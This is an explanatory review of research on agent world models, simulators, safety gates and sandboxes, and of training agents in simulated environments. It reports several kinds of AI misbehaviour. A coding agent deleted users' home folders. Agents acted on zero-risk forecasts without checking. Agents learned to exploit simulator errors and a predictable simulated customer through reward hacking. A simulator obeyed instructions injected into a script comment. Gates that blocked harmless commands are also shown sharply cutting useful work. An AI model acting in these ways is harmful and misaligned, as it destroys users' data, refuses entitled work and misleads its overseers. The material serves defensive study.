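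During this training, a 32-billion-parameter model's forecasts improved from 44% correct to 69%. The finished agent fixed 57.2% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software. An agent with matched training but no forecasts fixed 51.0%. Before the reward training, when both agents had only imitated recorded examples, they scored 46.4% with forecasts and 45.8% without, so writing forecasts in the right format did little by itself. With forecasts trained against real results but no reward for trust decisions, the agent fixed 54.2%.

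ANTE also provides a limited test of simulating rival options. When the model abstains or predicts failure, it can draft three alternatives, rank all four actions by its own forecasts and carry out only the top-ranked one. This added 1.4, 2.4 and 0.6 points for the three model sizes tested on SWE-bench Verified, but these gains are about the size of the variation between repeated runs, or not much larger. The ranking also places tests that the model expects to pass above those it expects to fail, even though a failing test may reveal more about the fault.

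A general warning that advice may be wrong is a poor substitute for this kind of training. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a benchmark that gives agents incomplete, incorrect, outdated or vague instructions. The instructions were written guides, not simulator predictions, and the models tested, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o, are now old. In a dungeon game, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 70% of attempts with a correct guide, 16% with no guide and 12% with a guide containing false details. In a navigation task, where it could recover from mistakes more easily, it succeeded in 72% of attempts with incorrect directions and 30% with none.

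Some agents saw evidence that a guide was wrong and followed it anyway. One had to collect corn from a farm where it was not yet ripe. The agent then found corn for sale in a shop, but refused to buy it because the guide said that corn came from the farm.

Fu and colleagues also told agents that the guide might be flawed and showed them an example of recovery. This raised success from 48% to 60% in a cooking task where stored ingredients had gone missing. With a correct cooking guide, success fell from 65% to 58% because agents began to doubt good advice. Success also fell, from 22% to 16%, when the directions gave the wrong number of steps. A warning attached to a particular prediction, such as "this assumes no other customer buys a kettle", gives the agent something it can check, but MIRAGE did not test warnings that specific.

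### Imagined states that turn out wrong

An agent that plans several steps ahead relies on its own estimate of each action's effects. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, measure errors in these estimates with a *hallucinated-state rate*. Their tasks consist of linked items, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed. After choosing an action, the agent predicts every item's next status, and the rate is the share of those predictions that are wrong. If the kettle agent predicts the status of ten orders and gets two wrong, its rate is 20%.

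Their remedy, *hybrid planning*, pairs the language model with a small neural network trained on recorded transitions:

1. The network predicts the result of every available action and estimates its value and risk.
2. The language model sees the highest-value and highest-risk options, chooses an action and writes down the state it expects.
3. A program compares the two predictions, dividing the number of items that both expect to change by the number that at least one expects to change.
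4. If the overlap is high, the action stands. If it is moderate, the program raises the action's risk estimate. If it is low, the language model receives the network's prediction and reconsiders.
5. The agent looks for a safer alternative if the risk is high, then acts and observes the real state.

Suppose the language model predicts that a reservation will change the stock and the reservation list, while the network predicts that it will also change the order's status. They agree on two items out of three, an overlap of 0.67. The measure compares which items change but not what they change to. If one prediction has the order completed and the other has it failed, the program counts that as agreement.

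Song and Cai's main result is an increase in task success from 66.8% to 83.8%. To run the comparison at scale, they used a program that imitates an agent instead of a language model. The program imitates an agent's choices, mistakes and responses to correction, with settings based on real runs of GPT-4o-mini. The result therefore depends on how well the program imitates an agent's responses to correction.

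In tests with GPT-4o-mini itself, hybrid planning cut the hallucinated-state rate from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens. The success rate was 100% with and without it. The paper's figures are not entirely consistent, however. Another comparison, also with the real model and on one of the same four benchmarks, gives success rates of 75.5% and 79.5%. In a separate task that involved following links through a database of facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, although the agent still got 79.7% of its predicted statuses wrong. Wrong beliefs about the state often don't harm the task, so their rate can't replace a measure of success.

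### Sudden failure as tasks grow

A second study, *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026), gives more direct evidence of what happens when an agent keeps track of the state on its own. Agents kept a written record of their surroundings, updated it after each action and used it to choose the next one. A separate program held the true state. In the main puzzle, agents moved objects between rooms and containers, and the researchers varied how many things they had to track.

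Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5. At 10, its success depended on how many conditions linked the steps, and at 20 or more it never succeeded. With few such conditions, its breaking point was about 14 in a finer search. The breaking point was about 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B.

Song and Cai compare the drop to water boiling and expect it to come later for stronger models, but GPT-4o-mini's lead over GPT-4o doesn't fit that pattern well. They chose this puzzle partly because a pilot had shown a steep drop, so performance on other tasks may decline more gradually. Ordinary errors can also build up into a steep drop if a larger puzzle needs more steps and each step becomes less reliable.

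The order of events is more useful to someone running an agent. In 71% to 78% of the failed runs near the breaking point, the agent's record of the state was badly wrong before its first invalid action, typically two steps before. The invalid action came first in at most 3% of runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main puzzle, the record's agreement with the true state fell from 84% three steps before the invalid action to 39% at the time of that action.

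A program could therefore compare the agent's record with a state server and flag any mismatch. With only two steps of warning, a check every ten steps would often come too late. If the server already holds the state, giving the agent a fresh copy of the relevant part before each decision is simpler than having the agent maintain its own.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

A fresh observation won't help if the agent doesn't recognise the problem it shows. Suppose the kettle agent reserves two kettles for an order, the customer cancels, and the agent refunds the payment but doesn't release the reservation. Every command succeeds, but the two kettles stay unavailable until somebody notices.

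*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) has language models plan 100 cooking tasks, and a program carries out the plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. The program immediately detects a failure if a plan tries to chop with no knife in hand. Cutting raw chicken and then vegetables on the same unwashed board breaks no rule at the time, but it can lead to what the paper calls a *latent failure*. The program tracks the contamination silently and reports it after the last step if the vegetables are served uncooked.

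No model produced more than 17 flawless plans out of 100. Latent failures appeared in 56 of GPT-5.4's plans, 32 of Gemini 3 Flash's and 29 of Claude Opus 4.6's, and many of these failures were impossible to repair afterwards.

Step-by-step feedback nearly eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures, which the feedback didn't reveal, became more common. With GPT-5.4, a standard method that observes the result of each action before choosing the next one reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, while latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions from replanning created more chances for latent failures to occur.

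When GPT-5.4 was prompted to predict how each action would change the state, check for broken conditions and hazards, and revise the action if necessary, its latent failures fell to 0.34 per plan and its share of flawless plans rose from 13% to 54%. Tracking the state without looking for hazards left latent failures at 1.13 per plan, while looking for hazards without tracking the state reduced them to 0.55.

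An external simulator that returns only the next observation can miss latent failures, such as a stock reservation left in place after an order is cancelled. To catch these, it has to return the state as well, and something has to check that state against rules such as "no cancelled order holds stock". The check should also run once at the end of the task, because before then an unfinished job may just be a step the agent hasn't reached yet.

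### When to look at the real state again

The kettle order failed because a second customer bought two kettles after the agent had read the stock. How soon a reading goes out of date depends on how often others change the record. If changes come at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per minute, the chance of at least one change in $t$ minutes is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the kettle stock changes once every ten minutes on average, a reading that is one minute old has about a 10% chance of being out of date. After ten minutes the chance is 63%. If only the agent can change a record, the agent doesn't need to reread it just because time has passed.

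Agents don't reliably notice such changes on their own. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark whose conditions change during the task, lists acting on an outdated state as one of the main failures. Agents called the same tools again with similar inputs instead of checking what had changed. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) makes some commands invalid and counts how often agents still use them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.33 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Adding a persistent memory cut Gemini's figure to 0.44 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, possibly because the memory preserved outdated commands.

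Telling the agent about a change works mainly if the agent then rereads the source. In a study by Liu and colleagues, agents kept using a false sentence after the file had been corrected. The researchers examined the runs in which one model, GLM 5.2, received an alert that the file had changed. The agent answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases when it reopened the file after the alert, and in 6 of 22 when it did not.

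Their own system, Concord, leaves less to the agent. It records the file and lines each observation came from, and a fingerprint of the file's contents that serves as a version number. When an edit affects those lines, Concord corrects the text in the agent's context if the change is small. If the change is large, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. When the agents were instead shown the exact changes and not allowed to answer until they had looked, they answered 31 to 38 correctly and used far more tokens.

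Concord has two gaps that matter outside the test. It detects only edits made through one tool, and it doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text. In the kettle shop, it might correct the stock figure in the context but leave in place a plan to go ahead because two kettles are available.

Together with the kettle example, these results suggest some working rules:

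1. **Reread just before an action that matters.** The agent needs only the facts on which the action depends, such as the stock and the customer's address. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) uses read-only checks of this kind to stop agents from acting on the wrong target after an unannounced change.

2. **Put the condition in the action itself.** Another customer can still buy a kettle between the rereading and the reservation. The agent should send "reserve two if at least two remain", and the shop's software should check and reserve in a single operation. If the condition is too complicated to state, the agent can send the version number of the record it read, and the software can refuse the action if the number has changed. The version check is stricter than necessary, because it also refuses the order when somebody has only corrected a typing error in the product description.

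3. **Discard whatever depended on the old version.** When the stock record changes, the program should withdraw every prediction that started from it and make the agent reconsider any plan built on those predictions. This requires each prediction to carry the version number of its starting state.

4. **Label each prediction as a prediction.** An entry could read: "PREDICTED, not executed: stock would be 1 after reserving 2; based on stock version 41, read at 10:02; ignores other customers." The program should write the label, since the agent may forget to, and should keep predictions apart from observations. Once the real action has run, its result should replace the prediction, so that the agent never finds both in its history.

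5. **Reread after a failure, before trying again.** A refused reservation is evidence that the state has changed. Repeating the same request tests nothing new.

6. **Check the outcome as well as the reply.** *STT-Arena* found agents that successfully moved resources around but never checked whether they had met the whole demand. After reserving the kettles, the agent should look for its order in the list of reservations.

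7. **Check what the data means after a software update.** *Experience Rot* (2026) includes changes in which a number keeps its range but acquires a new meaning, while the tool's description stays the same. If priority 1 used to mean "most urgent" and now means "least urgent", rereading the field returns a current value that the agent will misinterpret. A version number for the software, stored with the agent's notes, would at least show that the notes come from an earlier release. The agent could then test its understanding on an order whose urgency it already knows.

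## Checking risky actions in a simulator before running them

The clean-up script from the first section deletes system programs by mistake. It finds its project folder through an environment variable, a named setting that a computer makes available to the programs it runs. GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software, sets this variable to the project's location, but the agent's own machine doesn't. On that machine, the path that should lead to the project's "bin" folder leads to the system's /bin folder instead.

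Imgrund and colleagues use the script to show what can go wrong when a prediction decides whether a command runs:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The simulator receives the command and the session so far, and predicts what the terminal will show.
3. The agent looks for signs of damage in the prediction.
4. If it finds none, the command runs on the real machine. Otherwise the agent revises the command or drops it.

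The clean-up script passes this check because the simulator assumes the variable has its usual value. Reading the script more carefully would not reveal whether it is safe to run, because that depends on the variable's actual value on the machine, which the script does not contain.

Variables of this kind have caused real losses even when no simulator was involved. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained that in most cases the model had tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). Codex was running with full access, no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect) and no automatic review. A simulator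 might not have helped, because if it had simulated the redefinition as successful, it would have predicted the loss of a temporary folder.

### Seven hundred scripts

Imgrund and colleagues wrote short descriptions of scripts in seven categories, with each category meant to test one weakness, and had a free language model, MiMo V2.5, turn them into 100 scripts per category. They ran each script in a sandbox with limits of 30 seconds and 512 MiB of memory. They asked two open language-model simulators, the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model and Meta's CWM, to predict each script's output and exit code, the number a program returns when it ends (normally zero for success). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

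| What the scripts tested | Qwen: exit code | Qwen: output | CWM: exit code | CWM: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Embedded instructions | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Running time | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Details of software versions | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
| The outside world | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
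| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

CWM may have been at a disadvantage, because it has no official prompt for simulating a terminal and the researchers gave it Qwen-AgentWorld's.

The exit-code scores are misleadingly high because most scripts succeeded. Of the 700 scripts, 612 finished normally, 13 ended in an error, and 75 ran out of time or memory. A program that always predicted success would have scored 87%, a little below Qwen-AgentWorld and well above CWM. On the 88 scripts that did not finish normally, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right exit code about 41 times and CWM about twice. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that both simulators lean towards predicting success. A safety check depends on predicting failures, though a failed command is not necessarily harmful. Thirteen errors are also too few to measure accuracy on errors precisely.

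The researchers also let scripts run for up to an hour and asked the simulators to predict how long each script would take. Both simulators underestimated the time in 95% of cases. About 21% of the scripts had not finished after an hour, yet Qwen-AgentWorld predicted less than one second for 19% of scripts and CWM for 90%. These percentages probably describe only the 100 running-time scripts, because only 11% of all 700 scripts exceeded the 30-second or memory limit in the first test.

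### What the 95% headline measures

The paper's summary reports that attackers can cause wrong predictions "with up to 95% success rate". This figure comes from one cell of the table, where Qwen-AgentWorld failed to match the output of 95% of the scripts that depend on the outside world. It got 87% of the exit codes right on the same scripts. The 95% for running times is a separate result.

A wrong output does not necessarily lead to a harmful action. As with the sign-in check in *EnvSimBench*, a predicted time that is off by one second counts as a failure, but no sensible check would block a command for that reason. An attack succeeds only if the prediction hides something harmful, the agent accepts the prediction, and the real machine allows the command. The experiment tested only the simulators, without an agent deciding whether to run anything. Imgrund and colleagues deliberately did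 not publish an end-to-end attack, and they knew of no public agent system that relied on such a simulator.

Exact matching can also miss the most serious failures. The benchmark compared output and exit codes, but not the files left behind. If the clean-up script deleted the system's programs, printed nothing and ended normally, a simulator that predicted a silent, successful clean-up of the project would still get full marks. The scores therefore don't measure the share of harmful commands that a check would let through, and the true share could be higher or lower.

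They are still evidence against relying on average accuracy, because the scripts are short, a free model wrote them, and an attacker can try many times but needs only one success.

### Limits that no predictor can remove

The limit on predicting running time has a mathematical proof. No program can always tell whether any other program will eventually stop. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The first program would then be wrong about the second, so it cannot exist. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing published in 1936.

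The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but many programs are easy to judge. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) finds that leading language models are often right about whether a program will stop, but when a program won't stop, they frequently fail to produce a proof that a checking tool accepts. An agent also rarely needs to know whether a program will ever stop. It can always find out whether a script finishes within 30 seconds by running it for that long. The practical difficulty is that some programs have no known shortcut, so predicting their results reliably takes about as much computation as running them.

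A program's running time in seconds also depends on the processor and its load. *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced Meta's simulator, reports that the simulator did better than three other models at predicting how a program's running time grows with its input. This is compatible with its poor results on actual times, because a growth rate alone doesn't give a time in seconds. A model can also predict a script's answer correctly but not how long the script takes to run. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted 65533 for a script that calculates a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, but the real script was still running after an hour. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised the value.

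Simulators also can't reliably predict results that depend on chance. In one script, three processes each write a letter, and the order depends on how the operating system schedules them. The sandbox produced YXZ, while Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, the order in which the processes appear in the script. Qwen-AgentWorld made the same kind of guess on several other scripts. Even a perfect predictor could only give the probability of each order, and a second sandbox run might not have matched the first either. A random-number generator that starts from a known value is easier to predict because it always gives the same sequence, which code can compute exactly, but Imgrund and colleagues found that the simulators often failed there too.

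Supplying the missing facts about a machine's configuration can fix prediction errors that more general training cannot. For example, one script used an option added in a recent release of a disk-usage tool. Both simulators had learned what the option does and predicted success, but the command failed because the sandbox had an older version of the tool.

Both simulators showed a particular network connection as up, but the sandbox had no connection of that name. Querying the machine first would have prevented this error. It would not have established whether a remote service will still be available when the command runs a minute later, because conditions outside the machine can change after the prediction.

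### Limits that training may remove

Long outputs are a problem because the simulator has to write every word itself. When asked to simulate a script that prints "hello" a million times, Qwen-AgentWorld wrote the word 18,380 times and never reached an exit code. If the agent then reads this text, the operator pays for it twice. Such repetition needs no judgement, so a hybrid simulator could use code to produce it.

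A language model may assume that a function does what its misleading name suggests, or obey instructions embedded in a file it was only supposed to process (prompt injection). Qwen-AgentWorld largely avoided both mistakes. It correctly predicted the output of 96% of the scripts with embedded instructions, and in its written reasoning it sometimes identified those instructions as possible attacks. In the published example, CWM returned the false result specified in a comment, while Qwen-AgentWorld returned the correct sum. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict results, rather than to follow instructions in general, leads it to ignore text that doesn't affect the program.

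This evidence is encouraging but limited. The scripts came from general descriptions, and nobody refined them against Qwen-AgentWorld's defences. The scores also measure only whether the prediction was right, not whether an instruction could extract private information. That risk is higher in a simulator than in an ordinary terminal because a simulator needs the session's history to make its predictions. A password the agent has deleted from the machine may still be in that history.

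### Defences for a predicted result

As a first defence, Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the simulator details of the machine, such as its operating system, processor, load and current time, and letting it request more. For the clean-up script, the relevant detail is that the workspace variable has no value. The program around the agent could fill in every variable from the real machine before the simulator sees the command, so that the command explicitly shows the path to the system's programs. But nobody can list every fact that might matter, and the listed facts can go out of date. Environment variables also often hold passwords, so copying them all into the simulator's prompt would create a new way to leak them.

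Random values and dates must be the same in the simulation and the real run. The program chooses a random number or reads the date once, puts that value into the command before simulation, and makes the real run use it too. If the real run draws a new number, the simulation has checked a different case. Some values can't be fixed in advance, such as the order in which competing processes finish. Security keys shouldn't be shared with the simulator at all, because they have to stay secret and any key included in the simulator's prompt remains in its history.

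For the remaining uncertainty, the agent can ask for several predictions of the same command and see whether they differ. If a harmful result has probability $p$ and each prediction is a fair, independent sample of what could happen, the chance that at least one of $n$ predictions shows it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Disagreement between a simulator's predictions is a good reason to stop, but agreement is weak evidence that an action is safe. If an action has a 5% chance of causing harm, ten predictions would reveal the harm only 40% of the time, and it would take 59 to reach 95%. The real figures could be much worse, because language models don't sample outcomes in proportion to their real probabilities. For example, if a simulator nearly always predicts the order written in the script, its predictions will nearly always agree.

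Limits on time and memory work even when the prediction is wrong. They should cover the simulator's reasoning and output, the text that the agent receives, and the real program. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the simulator's estimate could help set the limit for the real program. A limit fixed by the operator seems safer, because both simulators often predicted less than a second for long-running scripts. Stopping a program halfway can also do damage, such as leaving a database half converted, so the operator needs a way to restore the earlier state.

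Before simulation, an ordinary program can strip out comments and unused functions. This removes one place for embedded instructions, but they can still appear in files that the script reads. Developers can also train the simulator on misleading scripts so that it learns to handle them, but neither measure gives it information it lacks about the machine.

Imgrund and colleagues advise treating both the agent and the simulator as untrusted. For the clean-up script, that means running it from an account without permission to delete system programs. The shell, which interprets the script, can also be set to stop when it meets a variable with no value. Either measure would have prevented the damage, whatever the simulator predicted. The program that makes the final decision should also refuse an action when its prediction is missing, since both simulators sometimes fail to finish their answers.

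### Gates based on predicted risk

Researchers have built several checks that predict an action's risk as well as its result. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses risky actions that look reasonable at first, such as upgrading the version of Python that a computer's own services depend on. A language model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the later effect on the task, then compares both with a list of safety rules. If the risk is too high, the agent is sent back to revise the action. The paper reports safety scores of over 97.6% on two benchmarks.

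*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate whose main advantage is speed. A small neural network keeps a numerical summary of the session and estimates whether the next action is dangerous in itself or part of a dangerous sequence. It does this without writing out a predicted observation, and a decision takes 25 milliseconds on average. In a live test, the agent behaved safely in 72.9% of cases and kept 90.4% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

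Results from an independent test were more mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with no predictions, with optional predictions, and with a gate, based on the design of *SafePred*, that could block an action until the agent revised it. One set of tasks was office-style digital work with rules about access and privacy, and the other was simulated household jobs.

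| Model | Digital work: safety score, no gate → gate | Digital work: completion score, no gate → gate | Household: completed safely, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

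The gate raised the safety scores of all four models in digital work, but three of them completed less work. In the household tasks, it raised only Gemini's score. Running with the gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without it in digital work, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. Optional predictions lowered the digital safety scores of two models, and in one recorded session the agent published a document after a forecast of zero risk without checking further.

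Zhao and colleagues then changed the gate's feedback to Qwen3.5-27B. When they replaced the explanation for each decision with irrelevant text but kept the decision, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and the completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, so that the gate blocked actions it should have allowed and allowed actions it should have blocked, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score fell to 13.7. A safety score therefore means little without the completion score, because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

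Forecasts further ahead were less reliable. In recorded sessions, several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy sometimes held up anyway, because most actions carried no risk. *Qwen-AgentWorld* was comparatively steady in this test.

Deployed coding agents have mostly used methods other than simulation to handle risky actions. Claude Code's auto mode sends shell commands to a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not their outputs. Codex confines the agent to a sandbox by default and automatically reviews only requests to go outside it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both systems, and neither description includes a simulator that predicts what a command will do.

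### Running the command in a disposable copy

If an agent's environment can be copied, the agent can run a command in the copy to see what it does. *ShellVis* (2026) describes a Linux tool called try, which runs a command in a partial sandbox, lists the files it would change, and lets the user decide whether to apply the changes.

Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, automates the decision:

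1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and cuts off the network.
2. It runs the command and records file changes, attempted connections, reads of protected files, and output.
3. It condenses the record into a report, typically under one kilobyte.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed workspace. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

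An allowed command runs only once, and the agent keeps the result that Caper checked. Random values and the order of competing processes therefore can't differ between the check and the real run.

To test the system, Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also replaced the observed effects with predictions from a language model that could read the command and the files it used, which allows a direct comparison between predicting a command's effects and running it.

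| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. This fell to 3.9% with predictions and 7.8% with observation, a difference of four tasks that could be chance. But the model with predictions also blocked most of the harmless commands, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program that the predictor couldn't read. Observation removed nearly all these needless refusals. The approver using predictions erred towards refusal, while the two simulators in the 700-script test erred towards predicting success, so the direction of the errors depends on the model and its instructions.

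On a more varied set of 682 tasks, Caper also cut harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, compared with between 14.8% and 18.8% for five approval systems that judged only text. But Caper also reduced the share of tasks completed safely from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent declined or paused more often. Creating and removing the snapshot added about half a second to an allowed command, and the approving model added about three seconds.

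In the test by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, running each action in a sandbox did no better than predicting its result. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion with sandbox results, compared with 85.1 and 82.4 with predictions. This is probably because many violations concerned who may read or share which information, which a model can often judge from the request and the rules. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the harm was hidden inside a tool, and only running the tool would reliably reveal it. Checking one action at a time also can't rule out later violations, even if each result is accurate.

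How useful a copy is depends on how well its results are checked. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a sandbox that takes a snapshot before a risky command and restores it only if the command exits with an error code. This protects against commands that fail partway through, but if the clean-up script's deletion finished without an error, the sandbox would keep the result.

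Restoring a snapshot also can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a sent message or a payment. Caper disables the network for this reason, but a command that needs a live service will then behave differently. A hostile program might recognise the sandbox or delay its harm until after the check, and neither of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks included such a program. Keeping the tested workspace also depends on nobody else having changed the original since it was copied. That holds for a coding agent with its own workspace, but not for the kettle shop, where replacing the live database with the tested copy would erase any order that arrived during the check.

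A simulation's result can become outdated if a shared system changes between the check and the action. Many cryptocurrency wallets simulate a transaction and show the user the expected result before asking for a signature. ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports a theft of 143.45 ETH, worth about $461,000, from a user who relied on such a preview. According to SC Media's *transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets*, the preview showed a small gain, and the attackers changed the contract's state before the transaction went through. The simulation could have been correct when it ran. A safer design makes the transaction itself conditional on the expected result.

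## Training an agent in a simulated environment

An agent that checks its actions in a simulator calls it a few times per task, but training takes far more calls. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on online shopping tasks, and each full run took 19,200 attempts of up to 15 actions. Over so many attempts, a recurring mistake can become one of the agent's habits.

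### Why developers simulate

One reason to train an agent in a simulated environment is speed. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) train agents that design and run machine-learning experiments. A language model can write many attempts at once because the attempts share computation, but each experiment needs its own sandbox and processor time, so the resources needed grow in proportion to the number of experiments. Yang and colleagues used a language model to predict most of the results and ran only about 10% of the groups of attempts for real, which made training three to four times as fast.

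An agent that learns by trial and error also makes many errors, and some can't be undone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, give the example of deleting an item on a live website. They add that most such environments can't be reliably reset to the starting state, which the agent needs to try the same task again.

A simulator can produce situations that are rare in reality. The kettle shop's payment service might fail once a month, but a simulated one can fail on every third order. A simulator can also stand in for software that nobody has time to install. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with more than 5,000 tools this way. The simulator replayed a recorded response if one existed and otherwise had a language model write one. The agent scored 8 to 12 points higher on three benchmarks than the same model trained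 only on examples.

### Learning by comparing eight attempts

Reinforcement learning needs a *reward*, a number that says how well an attempt went. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), what counts is how the reward compares with those of other attempts at the same task:

1. The agent attempts one task several times, say eight. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
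2. Each attempt receives a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
4. It adjusts the model to make the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

The score, or *advantage*, of attempt $i$ is

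$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the group's average and $s$ the standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, every score is zero.

Suppose that two of eight attempts to order a kettle succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores $0.75/0.43$, or about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. Now suppose the simulator wrongly marks one failure as a success. The average rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.48, and all eight scores change:

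| Attempts | Correct rewards | One failure marked as a success | All eight marked as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two real successes | +1.73 | +1.29 | 0 |
| The mislabelled failure | −0.58 | +1.29 | 0 |
| The other five failures | −0.58 | −0.77 | 0 |

If the simulator wrongly marks one failed attempt as a success, training reinforces that attempt as strongly as the two real successes, and reinforces those two less than it should. If the simulator marks all eight attempts as successes, the agent learns nothing from the task, even though two attempts completed it correctly.

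If all eight attempts had really failed, the correct scores would also have been zero, so the eight wrong labels would not have affected the update, even though a single wrong label in the first group changed the whole update. The number of errors a simulator makes is therefore a poor measure of their effect on training.

These figures leave out the weighting in Mao and colleagues' version, which weights each attempt by its number of actions when calculating the average and the spread.

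### How an agent comes to exploit a mistake

Suppose the simulated kettle shop confirms some orders in which the agent hasn't chosen a colour, and the real shop rejects them. Early in training, the agent doesn't choose a colour in a few attempts. Those attempts earn the same reward as proper orders, so training reinforces the omission, which then appears in more attempts and is reinforced again. The agent ends up placing more of the orders that the simulator gets wrong, even though the simulator is no worse than it was at the start.

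Random mistakes are less dangerous than consistent ones. Yang and colleagues split the simulated reward $\hat r$ into the true reward and two kinds of error:

$$\hat r = r + b + \xi$$

The *noise* $\xi$ averages out over repeated predictions, but the *bias* $b$ remains. The paper then proves an upper limit on how far the trained agent can remain from the best achievable result. One part of that limit shrinks with more training, and the part due to noise shrinks if the program adjusts the model in smaller steps. Neither change shrinks the part due to bias. A biased simulator may still do less harm than the limit allows. For instance, a bias that raises all eight rewards equally disappears when the program subtracts their average.

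*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relates this problem to *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward but serves the designer's real aim badly. Whenever a simulator ranks two strategies in the wrong order, the error can be rewritten as reward hacking, but not vice versa. If the agent is limited to a short list of strategies, then, with a few exceptions, there is an imperfect reward that never reverses the ranking of any two of them. The paper gives a counterexample showing that this guarantee doesn't hold for simulators, so limiting the agent's strategies helps less than one might hope.

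An agent can exploit a simulated person too. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), real code ran the database and checked the final result, and a language model played only the customer. When the customer's replies barely varied, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than with a more varied customer, but its performance on a customer-service benchmark got worse. *LOGIGEN* attributes this to agents learning phrasings that draw extra hints from a predictable customer. In robotics, *WoVR* (2026) shows a simulator predicting a successful grasp where the real arm fails, which gives the robot credit for a failure.

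### The shopping study

Mao and colleagues used WebShop, in which an agent searches a catalogue of 1,000 products and buys one that fits a customer's description. An attempt succeeds only if the purchase meets every requirement, including options such as size and colour. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, and the WebShop simulator came from *From Word to World*, where WebShop had the lowest consistency ratio of the four environments tested. The simulator predicted both the pages and whether the purchase succeeded, and the agent's reward was the predicted success or failure.

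Each update to the agent used 16 groups of eight attempts, with one group per task. The researchers compared several ways of dividing the groups between the simulator and the actual WebShop software.

| Training schedule (150 updates) | Groups run in the actual software, out of 2,400 | Success on 200 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual software only | 2,400 | 63.5% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 56.5% |
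| Random half in each, from the start | 1,200 | 61.0% |
| 75 updates in the actual software, then simulator | 1,200 | 58.5% |
| 75 updates in the simulator, then actual software | 1,200 | 62.5% |
| 30 updates in the actual software, then a falling share of it | 1,440 | 64.5% |
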